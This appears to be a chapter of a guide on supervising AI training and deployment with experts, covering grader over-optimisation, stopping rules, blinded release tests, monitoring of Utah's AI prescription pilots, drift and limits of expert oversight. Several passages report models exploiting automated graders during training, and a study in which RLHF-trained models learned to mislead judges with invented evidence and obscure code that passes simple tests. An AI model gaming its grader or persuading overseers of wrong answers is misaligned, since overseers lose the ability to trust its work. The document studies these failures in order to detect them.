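The weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine, only about four points below the strong one, whereas the gap was more than nine percentage points by the panel's verdicts. The gaps aren't strictly comparable because the measures differ. But the panel and the strong grader may share some mistakes, which would make the strong grader look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used together as graders, provided only about as much independent evidence as two would.

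The expert check also used answers from GPT-4 models rather than the long answers that training had produced, so it is evidence of the panel's general competence but not of its accuracy on the answers where exploitation occurred. A developer can use a panel of models for frequent checks, but should also have experts judge some of the newly credited criteria.

### Stopping, collecting new judgements and updating the grader

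Since training changes the answers, the grader needs new expert judgements along the way. Ye and Benton tested a procedure for collecting them with as little expert time as possible:

1. Experts comment on and score a sample of the model's answers.
2. The developer uses these comments and scores to improve the grader.
3. The model trains against the grader for a while, typically 50 steps.
4. Experts score about 100 new answers.
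5. If the experts' average score has not fallen by more than one standard deviation, training continues. If it has, the developer stops and returns to step 1 with answers from the current model.

The team tried two ways of improving the grader. The one that took fewer resources was to rewrite its instructions, for example by adding a rubric based on the expert's comments. The other was to retrain the grader to reproduce the expert's written judgements. Retrained graders were harder to exploit, so in experiments that used them, the team updated them every few hundred steps without waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

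In one experiment, a small model learned to write short stories, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI safety research. The team first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements, and counted the resulting improvement as 100%. The table shows what percentage of that improvement each method achieved and how many fewer expert judgements it used.

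| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, stopping before quality fell | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with rewritten instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained grader | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Retrained grader, with more judgements | 100%, with 3 times fewer | |

Rewriting the instructions helped with the stories but not with the research plans, where the original grader already did slightly better. Retraining worked in both cases, but it initially needed thousands of judgements because small amounts of retraining made the grader worse. The lightest version for stories started with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 at each update. At GDPval's 109 minutes per judgement, the first 3,000 would take about 5,450 hours. The method is therefore practical for short answers but still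 requires a lot of expert time for long professional documents.

The grader needed the expert's written comments. When it was trained only on the scores, it became exploitable within 200 steps after every update, even with as much data as the most expensive version. Training on the comments alone worked as well as training on both. Developers who can get only one of these from their experts should therefore ask for comments.

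The "expert" in these experiments was another language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans. The savings show how efficiently a small model can learn a stronger model's judgement, which may be easier than learning a human's because Opus doesn't get tired and writes pages of reasons for every score. A panel of psychiatrists with different standards would give the grader much less consistent judgements to learn from. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

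Two of their practical findings probably apply to human experts as well. Over-optimisation was difficult to reverse, so it makes sense to save the model at every check and go back to the last good version. A grader given answers from later in training also worked better than one given only the original model's answers. When the team restarted training from the beginning with a later grader, the story-writing model achieved the full improvement, which it had not done with the first grader.

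### A schedule of checks and stopping rules

The schedule below combines these findings. The numbers are reasonable starting points for short answers, not established standards.

| When | Check | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Two or more experts grade 200 of the model's own answers; the developer reports false and missed credit separately for each kind of case | The grader agrees with individual experts clearly less often than they agree with each other |
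| Before training | The grader scores blank answers, stock phrases and padded answers | Any of these earns credit it shouldn't |
| Every 50 steps | Experts check 200 newly credited criteria; software tracks length and repeated phrases | The share of undeserved credit is clearly higher than at the first check |
| Every 100 steps | Experts compare 50 pairs of answers, one from the current model and one from the original, without a rubric | Experts prefer the original model, or the current model's lead has clearly shrunk |
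| After every change to the grader or rubric | Experts grade a new sample of the current model's answers | The new grader fails the test that the first one had to pass |

Checking newly credited criteria uses expert time efficiently, because it concentrates on what the model has just learned to do. If experts reject 20% of 200 such criteria, the margin of error is about five and a half percentage points, or somewhat more if many of the criteria come from the same few answers. A sample of this size would clearly show a rise in the rejection rate from 20% to 40%, but not a rise to 25%.

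Fifty comparisons are enough to detect a large decline. If experts preferred the original model as often as the panel did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the original would win about 39 of the 50. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference would take several hundred comparisons. The lawyers in JudgmentBench typically compared two answers in about two minutes, so 50 comparisons would take them less than two hours. At GDPval's speed, 50 comparisons would take about 90 hours, so a developer working on long documents will have to check less often or use a panel of models between expert checks.

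Mahmoud and colleagues offer another warning sign that needs no experts or outside models. The developer shows the rubric to the model in training, has it write answers that follow the rubric, and measures how likely the model is to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises while training is working. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Developers can use this measure to decide when to call in the experts early, but it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

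The two expert checks also help locate the problem. If experts disagree that the answers meet the newly credited criteria, the grader is making mistakes and needs new examples or clearer instructions. If they accept the credits but prefer the original model's answers, the rubric is incomplete, and a stronger grader will only apply it more accurately. In either case, the developer should go back to the last version that passed both checks.

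The developer should write down the stopping rules before training starts, since a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. The final model should be the version that experts rated best, even if a later one earned a higher reward. As in an agreement study, the experts who make that choice should not have written the rubric.

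## Testing the trained system against experts before and after release

Training produces the version of a system that experts liked best, but that version may still do the job worse than the professionals it would assist or replace. The experts have mostly compared it with its own earlier versions, on questions like those it trained on. Before release, the developer needs to compare it with those professionals on cases it hasn't seen. After release, the developer has to keep testing it, because the users, the software and professional standards change.

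### How to run a release test

A sound release test has six steps:

1. The developer freezes the system, including the model, its instructions and any documents it can search.
2. The developer writes down how much worse than the experts the system may be, what counts as a severe error, and how many severe errors would block the release.
3. Someone outside the training team collects cases that the system has not seen, such as cases that arose after training ended.
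4. Practising experts answer the same cases.
5. Other experts, who had no part in training the system, grade all the answers without knowing who wrote them.
6. The developer reports the overall scores and the severe errors separately.

A test case is no longer new once the developer has used its result to improve the system, even if the model never trains on that case. A team that tests ten versions on the same 200 cases and releases the best one has partly fitted the system to those cases.

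The experts who trained the system are poor judges of it because it has learned their standard, so they will rate it highly even where that standard is wrong.

Removing names is not enough to blind the graders, because the text itself can reveal who wrote it, as it sometimes did in GDPval. Putting every answer in the same format helps, and the developer can ask the graders at the end to guess which answers came from the system. If they guess right far more often than chance, the blinding failed.

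*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* tested how much blinding matters by having physicians rate chatbots' answers in two rounds, first knowing which model had written each answer and later without knowing. But the second round used different questions, so any change in the ratings could come from the questions rather than the blinding. Giving the same answers to two groups of experts and blinding only one group would be a cleaner test.

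The choice of cases also affects the result. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* checked experts' agreement on 100 cases drawn at random within each kind of task, so that the sample included several medical specialties and both simple and complex cases. A purely random sample of the same size might have missed a rare kind of case.

### The blinded test of MYCIN in 1979

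Most of these steps go back to MYCIN, Stanford's expert system for infections. An earlier test had been hard to interpret because the specialists judging it knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded comparison, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each received the same written summaries and recommended drugs before anyone had identified the cause. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

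Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and in a standard format. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each specialist first wrote down the treatment they would give, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most of the specialists | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
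|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65% was about as good as a specialist could expect, because the outside experts rejected nearly half of the Stanford faculty's prescriptions too. Without that comparison, the score would look like a failure. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin, as did four of the outside specialists. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory identified the infection, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

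Yu and colleagues counted missed infections separately because an untreated case of tuberculous meningitis is much worse than a debatable choice of antibiotic. But a prescriber can avoid missing infections by giving everyone several powerful drugs. The county hospital's doctors missed no infections, yet in six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one drug or none would have been enough. A test that counts severe errors should therefore also measure excessive caution.

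MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80, and all 80 came from the same ten cases. The safer conclusion is that the program matched the specialists rather than beat them. The study also tested advice on paper, and Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program and whether it would help patients.

### Setting the margin

The release test should show that the system isn't worse than the experts by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a very small test will rarely find one even if the system is much worse. The system passes if:

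(experts' score − system's score) + 1.96 × standard error < margin

Suppose independent graders accept 90% of the experts' answers and 88% of the system's, and the developer has set a margin of five percentage points. The standard error measures how much this two-point difference could vary by chance.

| Answers from each side | The system could be worse by as much as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 points | Not shown |
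| 500 | 5.9 points | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | Pass |

The scores are the same in every row, but only the largest test supports a release. Giving the system and the experts the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed, because differences in difficulty then affect both equally. Even so, grading 2,000 long documents at GDPval's pace would take about 3,600 hours, so the developer of a system that produces such documents may have to accept a wider margin or limit the release.

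Before seeing any scores, the developer has to choose the margin by which the system may fall short of the experts and still pass, since almost any system can pass if the developer picks the margin afterwards. The developer also has to justify the margin. Users who have no other source of help might reasonably accept a larger one than patients who could see a specialist the same day.

In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. The diagnoses and orders they reviewed came from one of two models or from the doctor who had seen the patient. The clinicians marked each item they disagreed with and added anything missing. The sources would count as equivalent if their average totals differed by less than one item per visit, a margin that clinicians can easily picture. Whether this margin is strict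 depends on how many items clinicians usually dispute. The total also counts every disputed item equally, so severe errors need a separate count.

The system and the experts should also answer in the same form. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists in predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. In the main analysis, the model was non-inferior in all three phases of the illness. But it gave risk as a percentage, while the specialists chose among four levels. When the researchers converted the model's percentages to the same four levels, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase. The model also gave fewer falsely reassuring predictions, but only because it rated more patients as high-risk.

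### How many cases can rule out a severe error

Severe errors are usually too rare for a comparison of averages to detect. If a test finds none, the highest error rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 / number of cases), or roughly 3 / number of cases

A system that makes a severe error in 3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 cases.

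| Independent cases with no severe error | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

MYCIN missed no treatable infection in ten cases, but that result is consistent with a true miss rate of one in four. A single severe error also raises the upper limit on the error rate considerably, to about 4.7% for one error in 100 cases.

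The formula assumes that the graders notice every severe error. If they notice 80%, the limit for 100 clean cases rises from 3.0% to 3.7%. Two graders working separately will catch more, and it is worth asking them to look for dangerous advice before they score anything else.

Most ordinary cases give a system little chance to do harm. A developer can therefore add a second test set of only hazardous cases, such as those of patients who take warfarin or mention suicide. The developer should report these results separately, because the error rate on this set will be higher than in everyday use.

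### A trial of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Experts can grade a system's advice, but a developer needs a trial to learn what happens when people use it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language model at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The model read their notes during each visit and warned them about anything it classified as wrong or harmful.

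The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to the assistant and left 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts then decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the assistant, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer who had the assistant. With or without the adjustment, the trial didn't show that the assistant reduced treatment failures.

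Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits gave a more favourable verdict. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the assistant. On this review alone, the assistant would have looked like a clear success. Better plans may have prevented too few failures for the trial to detect, as failures were rarer than the researchers had expected. The assistant may also have improved the notes more than the care.

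Another possible explanation is that officers often didn't follow the assistant's advice fully. Experts examined 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A test of the model alone can't measure whether people act on its advice.

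Agweyu and colleagues call the assistant safe in their summary, but in their discussion they warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety, because they had set no non-inferiority margin and the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients in the assisted group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, they report. Few developers will run a trial that large, so most can only look for rare harms by monitoring the system in use.

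### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

Utah is attempting this kind of monitoring with an app that prescribes acne treatments. The company Nolla Health began the one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and photograph their face, and the app chooses from a list of preapproved topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages, based on the company's account.

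| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The app prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

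Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser says the second stage would cover the next 500 or so patients, bringing the total to about 600.

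To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If the app makes no severe errors with the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. If it makes none with the first 500, the rate could still be about 0.6%, or about 60 severe errors in 10,000 patients.

Those limits apply only to patients like the ones already treated. Suppose five of the first 100 have very dark skin, and the app reads their photographs badly. Five cases without a severe error are consistent with a severe error rate of up to 45% in that group. The company could reduce this uncertainty by enrolling more patients from such groups early, or by continuing to require physicians' approval for each group until it has enough cases.

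Counting adverse events can miss severe errors. A prescription that overlooks a pregnancy may do no harm, or none that anyone notices during the first stage, which lasts at least four weeks. Reviewers should record it as a severe error even if the patient is well.

The target of 95% agreement is also a weak test because 100 prescriptions is a small sample. If physicians would agree with 93% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, it would have about a 29% chance of reaching the target, and if they would agree with 96%, it would have about a 21% chance of missing it. The company reported more than 96% agreement in earlier cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, and its adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. Neither source reports how serious the disagreements were.

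Physicians' agreement with the app is easier to interpret when they choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice. Reviewers who see it first may go along with it, since people tend to trust AI output too readily. The company could have one of the two first-stage physicians prescribe from the photographs and questionnaire alone. That would also show how often physicians agree with each other.

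Once the company checks only 10% of prescriptions, the sample will catch, on average, one in ten severe errors. If the app writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a severe error in four of them, the monthly sample has about a 34% chance of including at least one. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch some of the rest, but not the errors that patients don't notice.

### What the other Utah pilots add

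Utah has set different targets for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the state allows monthly random samples. If those 1,250 cases included no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be 0.24%. The higher targets don't necessarily make the test stricter, because renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is easier than choosing one.

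Another company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. After about three months, physicians still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company graded each disagreement between its system and the physicians by medical risk, and reported none above "minor-to-moderate". Grading disagreements by risk is more useful than reporting an agreement rate, though the results would be more convincing if someone outside the company had done the grading.

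Later figures for Doctronic show how much an agreement rate can depend on the review process. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with the system in 91% of cases at first and 97% after a second review. If only the disagreements were reviewed again, the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Also reviewing some of the agreements a second time would show whether the first physician had missed any mistakes.

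Physicians and consumer groups have objected to these pilots. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. Occasional review is reasonable once a system has a long enough record, but a few hundred cases is a short record for a system that may treat many thousands of people.

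Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), makes the company responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. It also allows the company to give anonymised patient records to outside auditors the state has vetted. Physicians with no stake in the company could then re-examine a random sample, which is the check most likely to persuade a sceptic.

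### Auditing a system in use

An audit should begin with a random sample of real cases. Complaints are worth investigating, but they reveal only the mistakes that users recognise. If the chatbot wrongly tells the daughter in the warfarin example that her father is safe, she has no reason to complain.

Experts should also review a larger share of the risky cases, then weight the results to get the overall rate. Suppose a health chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month, and 500 of them concern dangerous drugs. Experts check 100 of those and find errors in 8%. They also check 100 of the other 9,500 and find errors in 1%. The simple average is 4.5%, but the estimated rate across all conversations is much lower:

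(500 × 8% + 9,500 × 1%) / 10,000 = 1.35%

The developer should report all three rates. Only one conversation in twenty involves dangerous drugs, so the overall figure would hardly change if the error rate in those conversations doubled.

Error rates go up and down by chance, so the developer needs a rule for when to investigate. A control chart plots the rate from each audit against a limit based on the system's normal performance:

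Upper limit = usual rate + 3 × √(usual rate × (1 − usual rate) / sample size)

If experts usually find errors in 5% of cases and check 200 a week, the limit is 9.6%, so 20 errors in one week would trigger an investigation. That would happen by chance about once in seven years. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the chart would take about two weeks on average to show it.

A rise to 7% would take about 14 weeks to detect, which may be too long for a medical system. The developer could shorten the wait by using larger samples or by adding a second rule that triggers an investigation after eight consecutive weeks above the usual rate. The developer should investigate every severe error without waiting for a chart.

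### Drift in the inputs, the system and the expert standard

Three kinds of drift can raise the error rate, and each needs a different remedy. The error rate alone is not enough to identify which kind has occurred.

| What has drifted | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Patients start asking about a new drug | Errors rise on new cases, but the system answers a fixed set of old cases as before |
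| The system | A supplier updates the underlying model | Its answers to the fixed set change |
| The expert standard | A new guideline changes the recommended dose | Experts give new verdicts on the same stored answers |

To tell changes in the system from changes in the experts' judgement, the developer keeps a few hundred fixed cases and runs them through the system every week. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so the developer should run each case several times before release to learn how much variation is normal. The developer also stores some old answers with the experts' original verdicts and mixes those answers, unmarked, into each new audit. If the experts now fail answers they used to pass, either their standard or the membership of the panel has changed.

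Fixed test cases lose their value if they leak into the training data or the team starts adjusting the system to pass them. The developer should periodically replace some of them and keep the rest, so that old and new results can be compared. Fresh cases from recent use also cover questions that nobody was asking when the system was released.

MYCIN shows how expert standards can change while a system stays the same. Its makers stopped developing it in late 1978. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics that MYCIN did not cover had changed how doctors treated several common infections. MYCIN would have given the same advice on the ten meningitis cases as before, so a test on fixed cases would not have revealed the problem. Only current specialists could have seen that its advice was out of date.

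The University of Michigan's hospital used a program from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, to warn staff that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, reports that the program began to raise false alarms when Covid-19 patients arrived in spring 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the link the program relied on between fever and bacterial sepsis no longer held. The hospital's committee on clinical AI withdrew the program in April 2020.

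The hospital noticed the Michigan failure because false alarms interrupt people. If the new patients had instead caused the program to miss sepsis, it would have raised no alarm, and the hospital might have found out only by auditing patients without alarms. The hospital also had a committee with the authority to turn the program off. Before release, every developer should decide who has that authority and what users will do while the system is unavailable.

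### Retesting after a change

An earlier test result may no longer hold after the system changes. A new model needs a new release test, because a model that is better on average may still be worse on some kinds of case. After a small change to the instructions, the developer can start with the fixed cases and the hazardous set, and repeat the full test if results on either get worse. After a guideline changes, experts need to revise the reference answers and rubrics before the system is retested, or it will lose marks for following the new advice.

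Developers who rent a model from another company should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of updates. If the supplier can't offer either, developers should run the fixed cases every day.

### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review any change to an AI medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the device's maker get permission for specified changes in advance. Congress created this option in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

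A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. For example, the maker might propose to retrain a scan-reading model every year and release the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of scans. A change that fails its test, or that the plan doesn't cover, has to go through the usual process. Plans are optional, and they cover changes the maker chooses to make, so they don't replace monitoring for changes in patients or medical practice.

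It isn't clear how these rules apply to Utah's acne pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor its performance throughout its lifetime, collecting and analysing data under a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if someone has died. Makers of medical devices report deaths and injuries under the EU's separate device rules.

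Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so providers should check the current consolidated text. They have little reason to wait for the deadline, because a provider that starts monitoring late will have no record of how the system performed when it was new.

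## What experts cannot reliably supervise

All the checks described so far depend on an expert's verdict. That verdict becomes less reliable when the system knows more than the expert, when its answers are unusually persuasive, when the outcome of the case is still unknown, or when there is more work than experts can read.

### When the system knows more than its judges

HealthBench tested whether physicians could write better replies than AI models. According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary, models such as o3 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, often wrote better replies than physicians working alone. When physicians could start from a model's reply, they improved on the older models' replies but not on the newer models'.

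The physicians may still have had something to teach the newer models, since noticing a dangerous reply is easier than writing a higher-scoring one. The rubrics also reward completeness, so a physician who shortened a reply to what a worried daughter could take in might have lowered its score. But if experts' edits no longer improve a model's answers, the edited answers are of little use as examples for it to imitate.

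A physician's judgement doesn't reliably improve on a strong AI system's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, AI help improved physicians' scores, but neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations from specialist physicists, whose own solutions serve as the answer key. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, GPT-6 Astra with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50.

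At first Astra seemed to have made several more errors, but its disagreement with the experts led them to recheck their own solutions to those problems. They found subtle mistakes, and after they corrected these, Astra's answer was right every time. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct. This is a real possibility, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

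For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine six widely used physics tests. The table shows what the physicists found when they reviewed 308 apparent or possible model errors.

| Source of the error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| A grader that rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
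| The model | 19 | 6% |

One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system but left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. In another case, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they found faults that lowered its score but missed any wrong answer keys that raised it.

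In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance found the same problem in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models were right on 61. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct choice, and on the other, experts chose a third option.

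Unanimous disagreement with the key is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but many faults don't produce it. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same set, and the models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. A developer who relied on this signal alone would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

Agreement among models doesn't settle which answer is correct on its own. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all 12 of its models got wrong according to the answer key. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. The researchers marked such questions for review but didn't call them errors, because no clinician had examined them.

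Even so, experts can often recognise a mistake they didn't notice by themselves, as the physicists did. Developers can have experts review every case in which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, along with a random sample of the rest. Experts may also remain better than AI at deciding which questions are worth asking. Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents asked to propose new physics problems tend to dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting, though they base this on experience rather than measurement.

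### How a wrong key penalises a correct answer

One of the faulty MMLU questions asks what happens to US net exports and economic output when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer given in the key was that both fall. Net exports do fall, but output stays the same because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

Suppose a developer trains a model on this question using GRPO, with eight answers in each group. An answer that matches the key earns 1, and any other answer earns 0. The table shows the advantage each answer would receive, assuming every incorrect answer matches the key.

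| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | None to reward |

When an answer key is wrong, training makes correct answers less likely and incorrect ones more likely. The rarer the incorrect answer is, the more strongly training reinforces each instance of it. A model that always answers a question correctly learns nothing from it, so wrong keys cause harm on questions where the model is still somewhat unsure.

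As with an automated grader's errors, a few unrelated wrong answer keys among thousands would probably do little harm, but the model can learn a misconception that many keys share. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect some errors in their training data and to use methods that tolerate them.

### Answers that persuade experts

People may approve of an answer because it is right or because it is convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences rewards being convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the answers and programs. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

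| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | Rose from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | Rose from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | Rose by 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. In the story task, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, they learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

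A later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. It reports that the reward models were not given the stories, so they had no way to check whether an answer was right. The models being trained were given stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reviewers repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward increased. They didn't repeat the human judging or retrain models in the other two settings.

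The original figures therefore probably overstate how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But the faulty version resembles a common mistake in expert review. Like a reward model that was not given the story, a lawyer who grades a memo without opening the cases it cites can reward only how convincing the memo sounds.

Wen and colleagues' judges were mostly students and freelance readers, but specialists are also vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

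| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's suggestions available. Half of them received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free suggestions. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

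Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians, who answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, and in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because the AI's answer had already convinced them.

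Two other studies report much less harm, but they count every assessment, including those where the AI was right and could not cause such harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) puts the harm from adopting wrong AI output at 0.2% of observations. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians dropped a correct answer when the AI was wrong in 17 decisions, which is 2.3% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which this could happen.

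The lower figure is more useful to a clinic that wants to know how AI advice affects its patients overall. The higher one matters more to a developer, because an expert supervisor's job is to notice when the system is wrong.

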